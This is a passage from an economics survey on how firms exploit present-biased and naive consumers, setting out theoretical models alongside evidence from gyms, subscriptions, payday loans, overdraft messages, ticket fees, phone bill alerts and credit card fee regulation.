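Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning disproportionate penalties for small delays. Suppose the law requires a single interest rate at which borrowers can defer any amount. A lender could then offer $200, ask for $150 next month, and charge $2 the month after for every dollar deferred. The high rate offsets the borrower's present bias, so she pays $100 each month. A borrower with β̂ = 0.51 would expect to pay about $101 and then $99, so her error would hardly matter. A borrower with β̂ = 1 would expect to pay $120 and then $60, and the ban alone may not help someone so mistaken.

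Heidhues and Kőszegi agree with the banking industry that such rules reduce lending, but in their model this is a benefit because naive borrowers were borrowing too much. The ban does have a drawback when lenders can't tell who is naive. Both kinds of borrower then sign the same contract, and the penalties naive borrowers pay subsidise the sophisticated ones, who pay on time. A ban shrinks that subsidy. Total welfare still rises if the naive borrowers are only slightly naive, but every borrower would oppose the ban because each believes she will pay on time.

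Many credit cards were free to those who cleared the balance in time, but charged interest on all purchases to anyone who carried over even $1. An obvious alternative explanation, that some borrowers can repay early and others can't and lenders tailor contracts to them, doesn't fit this pattern well. People unsure of their future finances should want the reverse, a loan that costs more at first and is cheap to reschedule, much as business travellers pay extra for flexible tickets. The theory fits ordinary mortgages for borrowers with good credit less well, because these often have simple payments and small penalties or none. Heidhues and Kőszegi doubt that those borrowers are free of present bias, and suggest instead that they have other sources of credit, which would undermine a contract with large penalties.

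### Menus that sort customers

Eliaz and Spiegler show how a monopolist can find out which customers are naive without data on individuals, by offering a menu of contracts and letting customers sort themselves through their choices. The customers' tastes all change in the same way after signing, but customers differ in how likely they think this change is.

In their casino example, a visitor wants to play a slot machine once and will pay up to $6 for it. But after one game, he will pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino lets him either pay $6 a game or get the first game free with the option to buy ten more for $49.99.

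A fully naive visitor expects to play once under either deal, so he takes the free game and then buys the other ten. A fully sophisticated visitor foresees this and chooses the deal that charges $6 a game, a price too high to tempt him into a second. Eliaz and Spiegler call the single free game the imaginary action and the eleven games the real one. The casino never expects anyone to stop after the free game, but it needs the offer to make the deal attractive.

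When customers have many different degrees of naivety, those below a cut-off all choose the same contract, which commits them to what they wanted at the start. Those above it choose exploitative contracts, and the more naive they are, the lower the price of the imaginary action and the more the firm earns from them. Some of these menus require a three-part tariff, with a fixed fee, an allowance and a charge for use beyond it. The firm in DellaVigna and Malmendier's model could not offer one because it could set only a fee and a constant price per use.

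A customer might become suspicious of a casino that gives games away. Eliaz and Spiegler answer that he either doesn't realise the casino knows more about his future tastes than he does, or thinks its knowledge applies to other people. This is plausible on his first visit but becomes less so as he keeps returning.

### Long contracts

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, challenge the view that these markets are generally inefficient. Most models of present bias have three periods, because that is the fewest in which it matters. But the "present" in present bias is usually no longer than a day, so a contract lasting years has hundreds of periods. Gottlieb and Zhang extend Heidhues and Kőszegi's model to any number of periods and find that the inefficiency can vanish.

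Suppose a fully naive person has $900 to spend over three months, and her enjoyment of each month is the square root of what she spends. Her β is 1/2 and interest is zero. Firms compete to manage the money. The winning contract gives her $400 in the first month and promises nothing in the second and $2,500 in the third. The firm could not afford to pay the $2,500, but it doesn't have to, because in the second month it offers her $400 immediately and $100 in the third month instead. She values this offer at 20 + ½ × 10 = 25, the same as the original promise (½ × 50 = 25), and she switches.

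She spends $400, $400 and $100, and her total enjoyment is 50. The best plan, $300 a month, would have given her about 52. In a longer contract, the firm offers her a new postponement every month, and each time she expects it to be the last. Her spending is therefore smooth until the final month, when she can no longer postpone the shortfall. With the same monthly income over 30 months, her loss falls from about 4% to 0.4%.

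The naive customer does better in this example than a sophisticated one, who would use the contract to give herself $600 in the first month and $150 in each of the others. The sophisticated customer's mistake comes in the first month, which keeps its full weight however long the contract is. The naive customer's loss comes in the last month, which counts for almost nothing in a long contract with ordinary discounting, so only that loss vanishes.

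The formal result assumes that people discount the future in the ordinary way, apart from their present bias, and that there is a limit to how much enjoyment they can get from one period. The example has neither feature, so its loss shrinks only as a share of the total. More importantly, the firm must know how present-biased the customer is, though it need not know how naive she is. If it doesn't know her present bias, it has to distort contracts to stop more patient people from taking offers meant for others and holding the firm to its promises. The contract must also be exclusive, because a person who can borrow elsewhere can undo any plan. The result therefore does not cover credit cards.

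The result also does not cover contracts that require effort. In those contracts, the firm exploits naivety by letting the customer believe that she will finish all the work in the next period. She keeps postponing some of it, and always acts on her short-run preferences, however long the contract lasts. The result is therefore more relevant to savings and insurance than to gyms.

Firms may still exploit customers when the inefficiency vanishes. If the firm has the bargaining power, the outcome of a long contract is efficient, in that nobody could gain without someone else losing, but the customer ends up worse off than if she had refused to sign. Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that only concern about distribution would justify intervening in that case.

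They also find that the right to cancel a short contract can protect strongly present-biased people from borrowing too much, since no firm will lend to a customer who can cancel. In a sufficiently long contract, the right can't make these people better off.

### When customers can learn about themselves

All these models fix the number of naive customers in advance. In Balzer and Young's *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), customers can become sophisticated, for example by spending time and thought or by paying an adviser. The depth of exploitation is what a customer loses by staying naive, and its reach is the share of customers who stay naive. Deeper exploitation gives people more reason to learn, so it reduces the reach.

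Suppose a course is worth $100 to a student who completes it and costs $50 to teach her, but when the day comes, she never feels like going. The only school in town charges $100. Sophisticated students choose a version with compulsory attendance, while naive ones choose a version that lets them skip classes, because they don't expect to skip any. If the share of naive students is fixed, the school makes no classes compulsory in the flexible version. Naive students pay $100, never attend and cost nothing to teach.

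Now suppose students can learn how they will behave, at a personal cost that is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If staying naive costs $100, everyone learns and the school has nobody left to exploit. Let x be the depth, F(x) the share of people whose cost of learning is x or less, and L(x) the value destroyed by exploiting a customer to that depth. The school chooses x to maximise its extra profit from naivety,

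[1 − F(x)] × [x − L(x)]

Here L(x) is half of x, because each skipped class would have been worth twice what it cost to teach. The best depth is $50. The school makes half of the flexible course compulsory, and half of the students remain naive. The possibility of learning has protected even those who didn't learn, but Balzer and Young prove that, in their model, it never ends the exploitation.

Competition can weaken this protection. Suppose an evening of gambling costs a casino nothing to provide and does a customer $10 of lasting harm. In advance she would rather not play, but in the moment she will pay $20. Learning costs are spread evenly from $0 to $6 for 90% of customers, and from $0 to $30 for the rest. To avoid prompting too many customers to learn, a monopolist sells only a short session, for about $2.17. Each naive customer loses $3.26, including the harm, and half of all customers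 stay naive.

Competing casinos would instead give each new customer $20 and charge $20 for the full evening. A naive customer expects to keep the money, but she spends it on the full evening and ends up $10 worse off. A casino that offered a smaller bonus and less play would lose her to a rival. Only 7% of customers now stay naive, because the danger is great enough that nearly everyone pays to learn about it. Including what customers pay to learn, the average loss still rises from $2.45 to $3.53, so a small number of naive customers doesn't show that competition has solved the problem.

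Competition benefits consumers in the course example, whatever their learning costs. Balzer and Young expect competition to help more reliably for goods such as fitness and health, which people underuse and where honest trade creates a lot of value, than for gambling or smoking.

Education can also backfire if it mainly helps the people who find learning easiest. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, scaled to the course, a programme lowers the cost of learning only for students whose cost was already below $50. These students were the most likely to react if the school exploited them too much. Once most of them have learned, the remaining naive students are harder to alert, so the school can exploit them more. The naive share falls from 70% to 50%, but the loss from staying naive rises from about $40 to $50. The average student's loss, including the cost of learning, rises from about $36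 to $37.50. A programme that mainly helps the people who find learning hardest leads the school to exploit less.

Cooling-off periods and prominent disclosures can have a similar problem. They rescue some people who didn't study the contract, which gives everyone less reason to study it. In another of Balzer and Young's examples, strengthening such a policy makes consumers worse off until it rescues about 53% of those who didn't study the contract. Beyond that point, consumer welfare begins to recover.

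These results depend on people correctly judging how much they would gain from learning about a weakness they don't yet know they have. Balzer and Young reply that a person can suspect she is prone to such mistakes without knowing which one she is about to make, and that experience or advice could produce the same response. Such a suspicion is more plausible for a mortgage than for a $3 monthly charge. When losses are small and spread out, few people have reason to investigate, so a firm can take a little from each customer without prompting many of them to learn.

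## What market data show about who pays

A flat fee or automatic renewal can suit sophisticated customers as well as naive ones, so economists can't tell from a contract's terms alone whether anyone is mistaken. They have turned to records of what customers did after signing.

### Gym members who rarely go

DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) uses billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, new members had three main ways to pay. A monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten months' fees, paid in advance, and expired after a year. A pass for ten visits cost $100.

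The main test covers 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 and went 4.36 times a month. Each visit cost them $17.27, compared with $10 with the pass, and 80% would have saved money by using the pass for the same number of visits. Those who joined before October 1997 spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

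These 866 people are a minority. Half of all members had corporate memberships, and employers often paid part of the fee. Across all monthly members, a visit cost only $10.35 out of pocket, close to the price of the pass.

The $614 also does not measure harm. A member who switched to the pass would use up part of it at each visit, and if her self-control is weak, she might go even less. In the contract model that these data test, free visits help a member with weak self-control whether or not she is naive.

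Delays in cancelling are harder to defend, because cancelling took only a letter or a visit to the club. Among full-price monthly members who cancelled, an average of 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. The gap was at least four months for one in five of them.

DellaVigna and Malmendier didn't know what these members had expected when they joined, so they surveyed 48 people at a shopping mall in California. The health club users they surveyed expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while the members in New England went 4.17 times a month. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because it compares the forecasts of one small group with the behaviour of a different group.

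### What the rival explanations predict

A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee to push herself to go. Someone unsure of her plans might pay extra for the right to leave at any time, which economists call option value. Both explanations fit the choice of contract as well as naivety does, but they differ from it in what they predict after sign-up.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened at the gyms |
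|---|---|---|
| Option value | Monthly members leave sooner than annual members | Monthly members were 17% more likely to remain after 14 months |
| Switching costs | People who stop going cancel within about four days | The average delay was over two months |
| Sophisticated present bias | People who stop going cancel within about five days | The average delay was over two months |
| Forgetfulness that members foresee | Members avoid automatic renewal | 89% chose the monthly contract |
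| Ignorance of the cheaper option | Members who know the price per visit choose well | 1,566 members whose health insurer had told them of a $6 price paid $10.31 a visit |

The four-day figure is calculated for a member who has stopped going and would save about $2.33 a day by cancelling a $70 contract. She may wait for a convenient day, but if cancelling takes effort equivalent to $10 or less on one day in five, waiting much longer than four days loses more than it can save. Present bias that she foresees adds only about a day if her β is 0.8. A naive member can wait far longer because she always expects to cancel tomorrow. With β = 0.7, a saving of $1 a day and a cancelling effort typically equivalent to $15, DellaVigna and Malmendier's simulation produces a delay of about two months, as in the data.

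The early retention data are also strong evidence against option value. Annual members went more often in their early months, so they should have been more likely to stay. But monthly members were 6.6 percentage points more likely to still belong in the fifteenth month, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. About 40% of annual members remained at that point. By the 27th month, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

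DellaVigna and Malmendier could not rule out that sales staff, who had reason to push flat-rate contracts, pressured members into them. They also could not tell whether members overestimated their self-control or their efficiency at getting things done. Either mistake would make members expect to go to the gym more often and cancel sooner than they actually would. Members who paid more per visit did take longer to cancel, but the correlation was only about 0.19.

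### Subscriptions and replacement cards

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of expired or lost bank cards as a natural test of whether subscribers are attentive. A cardholder who gets a new card usually has to give each subscription service the new details, or the subscription ends. If subscribers were already deciding every month whether to stay, a new card should have little effect on how many leave.

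The researchers used records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, from 2017 to 2021. About 2% of a service's original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

Some of them may have moved the subscription to another card, which the researchers could not rule out because they could not link different accounts held by one person. But petrol and grocery spending on the new cards returned almost exactly to its earlier level, so people hadn't generally stopped using the cards.

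To estimate how inattention affects revenue, Einav and colleagues assumed that a subscriber notices a subscription in only some months, and then cancels if it is no longer worth the price. She always notices when her payment card is replaced. In other months, the estimated chance of noticing averaged 18%. Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% compared with a simulation in which everyone always notices. The increase ranged from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where subscriptions lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9. This extra revenue made up 12% to 70% of each service's actual revenue, with an average of about 42%.

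A second model, in which subscribers notice the charge every month but find canceling a hassle, fits the data nearly as well. In this model, the hassle raises revenue by 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, but they call their evidence for this circumstantial. A reminder would help people who don't notice the charge, while an easier cancellation page would help those who do. Under either model, requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to renew would remove nearly half of the extra revenue.

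The estimates of what sellers earn from inertia include any earnings from customers who knew they would forget to cancel but subscribed anyway. The calculation also holds prices and the initial set of subscribers fixed, although a field experiment with a European newspaper found that automatic renewal deters some people from signing up. It treats everyone who leaves as lost for good, which probably makes the estimates too high, because about 20% of those who stopped for two months or more came back within the study's 25 months. However, some sellers can update card details automatically, so some subscribers with new cards never had to decide whether to keep paying. Allowing for this raises the estimates.

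### Payday borrowers' forecasts

A payday loan is a small loan, usually due on the borrower's next payday. The typical charge in the United States is $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391% a year. Many people borrow again soon after repaying, which critics call a debt trap. By 2019, 18 states had effectively banned these loans. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether borrowers expect to borrow repeatedly.

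In early 2019, researchers asked customers at 41 shops in Indiana how likely they were to take another payday loan within eight weeks, and then checked a state database of loans from all payday lenders. The 1,205 borrowers in the final sample put the chance at 70% on average. In the control group, which received no reward for staying out of debt, 74% borrowed again, 4 percentage points more than borrowers had predicted. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 103 experts to predict them. On average, the experts expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points.

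Most of the error came from inexperienced borrowers. Those who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points. The other three-quarters were right on average.

Although borrowers were right about their future borrowing, they wanted an incentive to borrow less. The researchers offered some borrowers $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and asked everyone how much guaranteed cash they would accept instead. The offer works like a gift of $100 combined with a $100 increase in the price of borrowing. Suppose a borrower thinks the higher price would cut her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. She would pay about $60 to avoid that increase, so if she trusts her future choices, the offer is worth $40 to her. If she values it at more than $40, she wants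 the incentive to avoid borrowing. Borrowers valued the offer at 30% more than this benchmark on average, even though the reward was uncertain and most of them disliked risk. The estimates of β (where 1 means no present bias) ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, and borrowers' beliefs about their own β were only slightly too high.

This weakens the case for a ban. A ban helps someone who borrows only because she wrongly expects to repay quickly, but it harms someone who expects to renew the loan several times and still thinks it worth having. If most borrowers forecast correctly, the case for a ban depends on newcomers, whose losses are limited if they soon learn. In the simulations by Allcott and colleagues, bans reduce welfare relative to existing rules, while limits on repeat borrowing sometimes raise it. Such limits can help even a sophisticated borrower, because they make her repay as early as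 she wanted to when she took the loan. According to an earlier version of the paper, for a ban to help, borrowers would have to remain naive and face little uncertainty about the cost of repaying.

Allcott and colleagues also show that when the cost of repaying varies unpredictably, borrowers who misjudge themselves slightly lose only a little, whereas in the theory of credit contracts without that uncertainty, even a tiny misjudgment can cause a large loss. In their simulations with a $500 cap on loans, borrowers get 89% to 96% of the benefit that people without present bias would get.

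There are three reasons to be cautious about these findings. The survey recruited people who had just borrowed, so frequent borrowers were more likely to be sampled, and newcomers probably make up more than a quarter of everyone who borrows in a year. It also compared people with different amounts of experience instead of following the same people over time, so the experienced borrowers may always have been better forecasters. Finally, borrowers can be right on average while many of them are wrong. In the survey, 36% said that in the past they had borrowed more often than they expected, and 25% said less often.

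*Time to Repay or Time to Delay?* (Carter, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides some contrary evidence. Payday borrowers who received extra time to repay behaved much like other borrowers, only a few weeks later. Naive present bias could explain this, but so could simple rules of thumb about repayment. The simulations also assume existing protections, such as caps on loan size and clear disclosure of fees, so they don't support removing those protections.

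### Are the losers poor, unsophisticated or both?

British bank accounts are an example of a cross-subsidy. Armstrong and Vickers's study of contingent charges, mentioned earlier, showed that a minority of customers pay large amounts in charges for unarranged overdrafts, often incurring them repeatedly. Heidhues and Kőszegi call this a "reverse Robin Hood" exercise because the people who pay are presumably poorer than average.

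But overdraft charges fall on people whose accounts are nearly empty, so they would fall more heavily on the poor even if rich and poor customers were equally good at foreseeing them. A better test would use a product that both groups buy at the same price.

In a study of subscriptions, Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of cardholders who had ever used their card for a cash advance, an expensive form of borrowing that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. The ratio of sellers' actual revenue to what they would earn if subscribers paid full attention was 75% higher for this group. They found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the area where cardholders made most of their purchases. These results suggest that the people who lose money are unsophisticated but not necessarily poor. However, a cash advance can also be a sign that someone has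 run out of money, and an area's average may be a poor guide to any one household.

Income is also a poor guide to naivety. The payday borrowers earned about $34,000 a year on average, yet most belonged to groups that forecast their borrowing correctly. Poverty seems to matter mainly because it exposes people to products with high charges, so a mistake of the same size costs them more.

### The cost of buying too much

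Heidhues and Kőszegi's estimate of the participation distortion in American credit cards, the waste from attracting people who value a card at less than it costs to supply, comes from the formula

loss = ½ × ε × (g / c)² × R

R is the card companies' revenue from cardholders, c is the cost of serving a household, and g is the gap between that cost and the price people expect to pay. The elasticity ε measures how strongly demand responds to the expected price. If ε = 1, raising the annual fee from zero to about $90 would reduce the number of cardholders by roughly 10%. The gap g is squared because a larger gap attracts more people, including people who value the card less.

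In 2009, card companies earned about $73 billion from cardholders, or $932 per household with a card. In a competitive market, that is also the cost of serving the household. Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that people think of cards as free, so the gap between the perceived and actual price is the whole $932, and they set ε to 1. This gives a loss of $36.5 billion a year, or $466 per household. Britain's Office of Fair Trading, then its competition and consumer authority, valued the direct benefits of all its work at about $25 per household a year.

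The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If people expect to pay $300 a year, the loss falls to $214. It is $233 if the elasticity ε is one half and $699 if ε is 2, and Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no study that had measured ε. In their main case, no household values its card at more than the card costs to supply, so banning credit cards would be efficient. Because this is hard to believe, they also give a variant in which half of the households value their cards at more than the cost, and the loss is still $350.

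The assumption that people foresee none of the cost is also doubtful, since payday borrowers foresaw most of their repeat borrowing. If cardholders expected to pay half of the $932, the formula would give a loss of about $117 instead of $466. The $466 figure is therefore more an illustration than a measurement, though the loss could still be large for a single market.

These figures don't include the transfers from naive to sophisticated households. If half the households were naive and cards looked free, each naive household would pay $1,864 a year for a service that costs $932, and the sophisticated households would pay nothing.

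### Whether experience cures naivety

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, followed 187 people who could do up to 40 screens of tedious work, such as positioning sliders, on each of two dates. Before the first date, participants gave themselves an average 61.4% chance of completing at least 20 screens on the second date. After working on the first date, they lowered this to 53.7%, still above the actual completion rate of 43.6%.

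Participants corrected less than half of their error. But one day's work gave them limited evidence, and they revised their forecasts about as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, requires. They learned equally well when the second task differed from the first. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that this kind of learning would eliminate naivety in the long run.

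The participants expected to learn little, but their forecasts improved eight times as much as their initial answers implied. People who underestimate how much a trial will teach them may skip it, for example by joining a gym without first paying for a few single visits.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that naivety may persist outside the laboratory because people forget what they did when months pass between relevant experiences, or because they blame a missed visit on a busy week. The gym records suggest that people may also learn without acting on what they learned. Annual members paid $15.22 per visit in their first year. Those who renewed paid $11.32 in their second, because people who rarely went tended to let their contracts expire, though this second-year group had only 35 members. Among monthly members, whose contracts renewed automatically, the price per visit rose from $17.27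 in the first six months to $22.56 in the next six.

The size of the loss may also affect whether people recognize their self-control problems, as in the model in which customers can pay to learn about themselves. Balzer and Young cite survey data in which people who correctly predicted their weight were further from their ideal weight than people who did not. This would make sense if severe self-control problems are easier to notice.

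## Field experiments and reforms that tried to fix it

Customer records can show that a mistake is expensive, but not what would happen if someone corrected it. Firms and regulators have tried mentioning a hidden charge, showing it earlier, sending a warning, changing what happens when the customer does nothing, and limiting the charge by law. Some of these remedies saved customers a lot of money, while others did little or showed the firm that it earned more when customers didn't think about the charge.

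### Advertising a cheaper overdraft

In 2012 Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's five largest banks, charged 60% annual interest on overdrafts, far more than a typical credit card. To find the rate, customers had to click through several screens or call the bank. Turkish banks advertised overdrafts to existing customers, and sometimes offered half off the interest, but they left out the rate.

*Unshrouding* (Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the bank on 108,000 customers who had an overdraft facility but hadn't used it for three months. From September to December, the bank sent each customer one of six text messages, often more than once. One message reminded customers that they could overdraw, without mentioning the price. Three offered a 50% discount on overdraft interest, either alone or together with a discount for using a debit card or for paying bills automatically.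 Of the other two, one offered only the debit card discount and one offered only the bill payment discount.

About 31% of customers overdrew during the experiment. The reminder, which advertised overdrafts without giving the price, raised overdraft use by about 0.9 percentage points compared with messages that didn't mention overdrafts. Customers offered overdrafts at half price were 1.2 points less likely to overdraw than those who received the reminder. The discount therefore brought the bank no extra borrowers, since overdraft use in that group was about 0.3 points lower than among customers whose messages didn't mention overdrafts, a difference that may be chance.

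Alan and colleagues conclude that customers underestimate the cost of overdrafts and think about it only when something prompts them. An offer of cheaper interest reminds them that there is interest to pay. The discounts on debit cards and bill payments had no such effect, so customers weren't simply put off by promotions. Customers who received the overdraft discount also didn't use the bank's other services any less, which is evidence against mistrust of the bank as the explanation.

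The effect was small and came mostly from the combined offers. The overdraft discount alone reduced use by 0.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Adding the debit card discount brought the reduction to 1.7 points. A single message had no measurable effect. The bank would not let the researchers state the 60% rate, so the experiment tested only a hint about the price, and a blunter warning might have reduced use more.

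The bank had a financial reason not to mention the price of overdrafts. Customers who overdrew less didn't keep more money in their accounts, so nothing offset the interest the bank lost. This supports the assumption behind the curse of debiasing, that a firm loses money when its own customers start to notice a charge. The experiment doesn't show whether a rival could have won those customers by warning them, because they all already banked with Yapi Kredi.

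A consumer group running its own campaign would also have to keep repeating its warning, because both effects disappeared about two months after the messages stopped. Banks could answer with cheerful reminders that money was available. In May 2013, Turkey's central bank took a different approach and capped overdraft rates. Bank shares fell by 1.4% when the cap was announced, and those of the bank most reliant on overdrafts fell by 2.1%, so investors apparently didn't expect banks to recover all the lost revenue elsewhere.

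### Ticket fees at the start or at checkout

StubHub, an American marketplace for resold event tickets, charges buyers a fee of about 15%. Buyers can't avoid the fee and always see it before paying, so standard theory suggests that it shouldn't matter which page it appears on.

From January 2014, StubHub included the fee in the first price visitors saw. In August 2015 it ran an experiment on several million American visitors. Half continued to see full prices, and the other half saw the fee only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) reports that the second group spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent 5% more because they chose better seats.

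Suppose a visitor wants to spend $100. If the site shows full prices, she chooses an $87 ticket, which is displayed as $100 with the fee included. If the site leaves out the fee until checkout, she chooses a ticket listed at $100 and then sees a total of $115. She could go back and look for a cheaper seat, but fewer than a quarter of visitors in her position did. Those who did still saw prices without the fee, so they had to work out each total themselves or return to the checkout to see it.

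Only 19% of visitors who first saw the fee at the final step completed the purchase, compared with 33% of those who had seen full prices throughout. But showing the fee late brought so many more people to that step that StubHub still sold more tickets.

Experience helped buyers only a little. Hiding the fee until checkout still raised spending by 15% among people with at least ten earlier visits. On 1 September, StubHub began showing fees only at checkout across the whole site. Over the next three months, buyers who had already seen the fee appear at checkout during the experiment spent as much as buyers who were new to it, so one encounter had apparently not taught them to allow for the fee. People who bought when the fee was hidden until checkout were also slightly more likely to come back within a year, although this difference nearly disappeared among people who had logged in before the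 experiment.

Sellers also adapted to the switch. They listed more front-row seats, which buyers were now more willing to choose, and more often set round pre-fee prices, because buyers now saw those prices first.

An earlier StubHub experiment suggests that visitors weren't only reacting to an unfamiliar display. In 2012, when StubHub normally revealed fees late in the purchase, it showed full prices upfront for 33 of 99 football matches. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches. This estimate is much less precise, but the effect is in the same direction even though full prices were the unfamiliar display this time.

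Revealing fees late doesn't always benefit the seller. Blake and colleagues discuss an experiment at a German cinema in which customers who learned of a surcharge for 3D films at checkout started more purchases but also abandoned more, and the two effects cancelled out. StubHub's result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that honest firms will outcompete the others. The company had shown full prices for twenty months, but stopped after measuring what it would gain by doing so. A rule that requires every seller to show full prices removes that temptation. Since 2012, the US Department of Transportation has required airlines to include fees in their advertised prices.

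### Warnings about a growing phone bill

American mobile-phone contracts used to combine a monthly fee, an allowance of minutes and a high charge for each extra minute. Customers who lost track of their calls could get a much larger bill than they expected, a problem known as bill shock. Phone companies agreed, under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission, to alert customers who went over their allowance.

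Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to estimate what such alerts would have done. They found that customers didn't keep track of their past use, so an alert would have told them something they didn't know. Customers also underestimated how much their calling would vary from month to month. But in their model, if phone companies can change their prices in response, the alerts make the average customer $33 a year worse off.

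A useful warning can leave a customer worse off if the company responds by raising its fee. Suppose a woman pays $40 a month for 300 minutes and, without noticing, runs up an average of $10 a month in extra charges. The extra calls are worth $4 to her and cost the phone company almost nothing. With an alert, she stops at 300 minutes, saves $10 and gives up calls worth $4, so she gains $6. But the company loses about $10 a month. If it then raises the monthly fee to $50, she pays as much as before without the extra calls, which leaves her $4 a month worse off than she was before the alert.

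Grubb points out in *Dynamic Nonlinear Pricing*, a review of this research, that when customers are inattentive, firms may use surprise penalty fees either to exploit their mistaken expectations or to charge different customers different prices more efficiently. In the second case, removing the surprise can make pricing less efficient, even if customers dislike the fees.

The $33 figure may not be reliable, because it comes from a simulation rather than from what companies charged after the alerts began, and the bills came from customers of a single phone company. Jiang (2014) used nationally representative data covering all the companies and found that the rules would benefit consumers on average, but that the gains would go to heavy users and most consumers would lose. The two studies disagree about the average effect, but neither finds that warnings help everyone who receives them.

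### Renewing or ending a subscription by default

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which a large European newspaper offered trial subscriptions to 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Some renewed automatically, and others ended unless the reader chose to continue. Automatic renewals cost less for the first two months, then €34.99 a month. The researchers compared groups in which both kinds of trial required payment details.

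Readers who were sure they would cancel in time should have accepted both kinds of offer equally often. But 35% fewer readers subscribed during the trial period when the offer renewed automatically. By a rough calculation, automatic renewal deterred as many people as adding €4 to the price of the trial would have.

Those who did accept often failed to cancel. For several months after the trial, readers who had seen the automatic renewal offer spent 20% to 38% more days as subscribers. In a given month, a subscriber who wanted to cancel had about an 85% chance of failing to do so, close to the rate of inattention that Einav and colleagues estimated from bank card records. Many subscribers were paying for a subscription they weren't using. In one comparison, only 49% of people whose subscriptions had renewed automatically visited the website in the two weeks after the trial, compared with 91%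 of those who had chosen to renew.

The extra subscriptions gradually disappeared as people cancelled, and after about a year the two defaults produced similar numbers of subscription days. Over nearly two years, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed when their first offer renewed automatically. Automatic renewal still never lost the newspaper revenue. It stayed about 2.5 cents ahead for each reader who saw the offer, although the difference was no longer statistically significant from the sixteenth month. A publisher would choose automatic renewal if it cared about next quarter's revenue, but might not if it wanted a large readership.

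Miller and colleagues used a model of readers' choices to estimate how many foresaw their own inertia. In their main estimate, 46% of readers were prone to leaving subscriptions running, and only 8% of those didn't know it. That makes just under 4% of all readers naive. Other ways of selecting the sample raise the naive share to as much as 11%.

This changes how to interpret the earlier evidence from gyms and bank cards, which came from people who had already signed up. At the newspaper, sophisticated readers were more likely than naive ones to avoid automatic renewal, so naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted it as among readers in general. A company's customer records can therefore contain many costly mistakes even when most people who saw its offer avoided them.

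The estimates depend on assumptions about why readers declined. A reader may decline because she expects to forget to cancel, or because she dislikes the newspaper's tactics. The model allows for such dislike and puts its value at only about 3 cents a month, but readers' reasons can't be observed directly. Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, and those who declined could still read some articles free. People may be less careful when they need a product at once and have no free alternative.

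### Limiting credit card fees

Before 2010, American card companies earned much of their fee income from people with weak credit. Cardholders with credit scores below 620 paid fees equal to 23% of their average balance each year, plus about 21% in interest. They were also the banks' most profitable group.

The CARD Act of 2009 restricted two of the largest credit card fees. From February 2010, a bank could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if they had agreed to such fees beforehand. From August 2010, a late fee generally could not exceed $25, or $35 if the customer had also paid late in the previous six months. The law did not cover small business cards, which the same banks issued on similar terms. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared consumer and small business cards across 160 million accounts at the eight largest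 banks. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both types equally, such as the recession.

Fees for exceeding the credit limit fell almost to zero as soon as banks needed the customer's agreement to charge them. Banks mostly continued to approve the purchases but stopped charging the fee. Revenue from late fees also fell, and cardholders didn't pay late more often even though it had become cheaper. This suggests that many late payments were accidents rather than choices to borrow for a few more days.

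Among cardholders with credit scores below 660, total fees fell by 5.3% of balances, or about $58 per account each year. They fell by about $8 for everyone else. If the rest of the market responded in the same way, the law saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year.

Critics had predicted that banks would recover the lost fees in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues looked for higher interest charges among cardholders with credit scores below 660, from the time the law passed, and found none. They estimate that banks recovered almost nothing, and they can rule out with 95% confidence that banks recovered more than 61% of the lost fees. Banks could therefore have recovered half of the fees without the study detecting it. Even at the 61% limit, borrowers would have kept 39% of the savings.

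Other fees didn't rise, and credit limits didn't fall. The estimate for new accounts is too imprecise to show whether some people found it harder to get a card. The data also end less than two years after the first restrictions took effect, so they can't show whether banks later invented new fees.

The same law also required card statements to show how long it would take to clear the debt with minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years. The share of cardholders paying roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved. Many cardholders never saw the figures because people who banked online rarely opened the full statement, which may partly explain the small effect.

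### Why some remedies worked better

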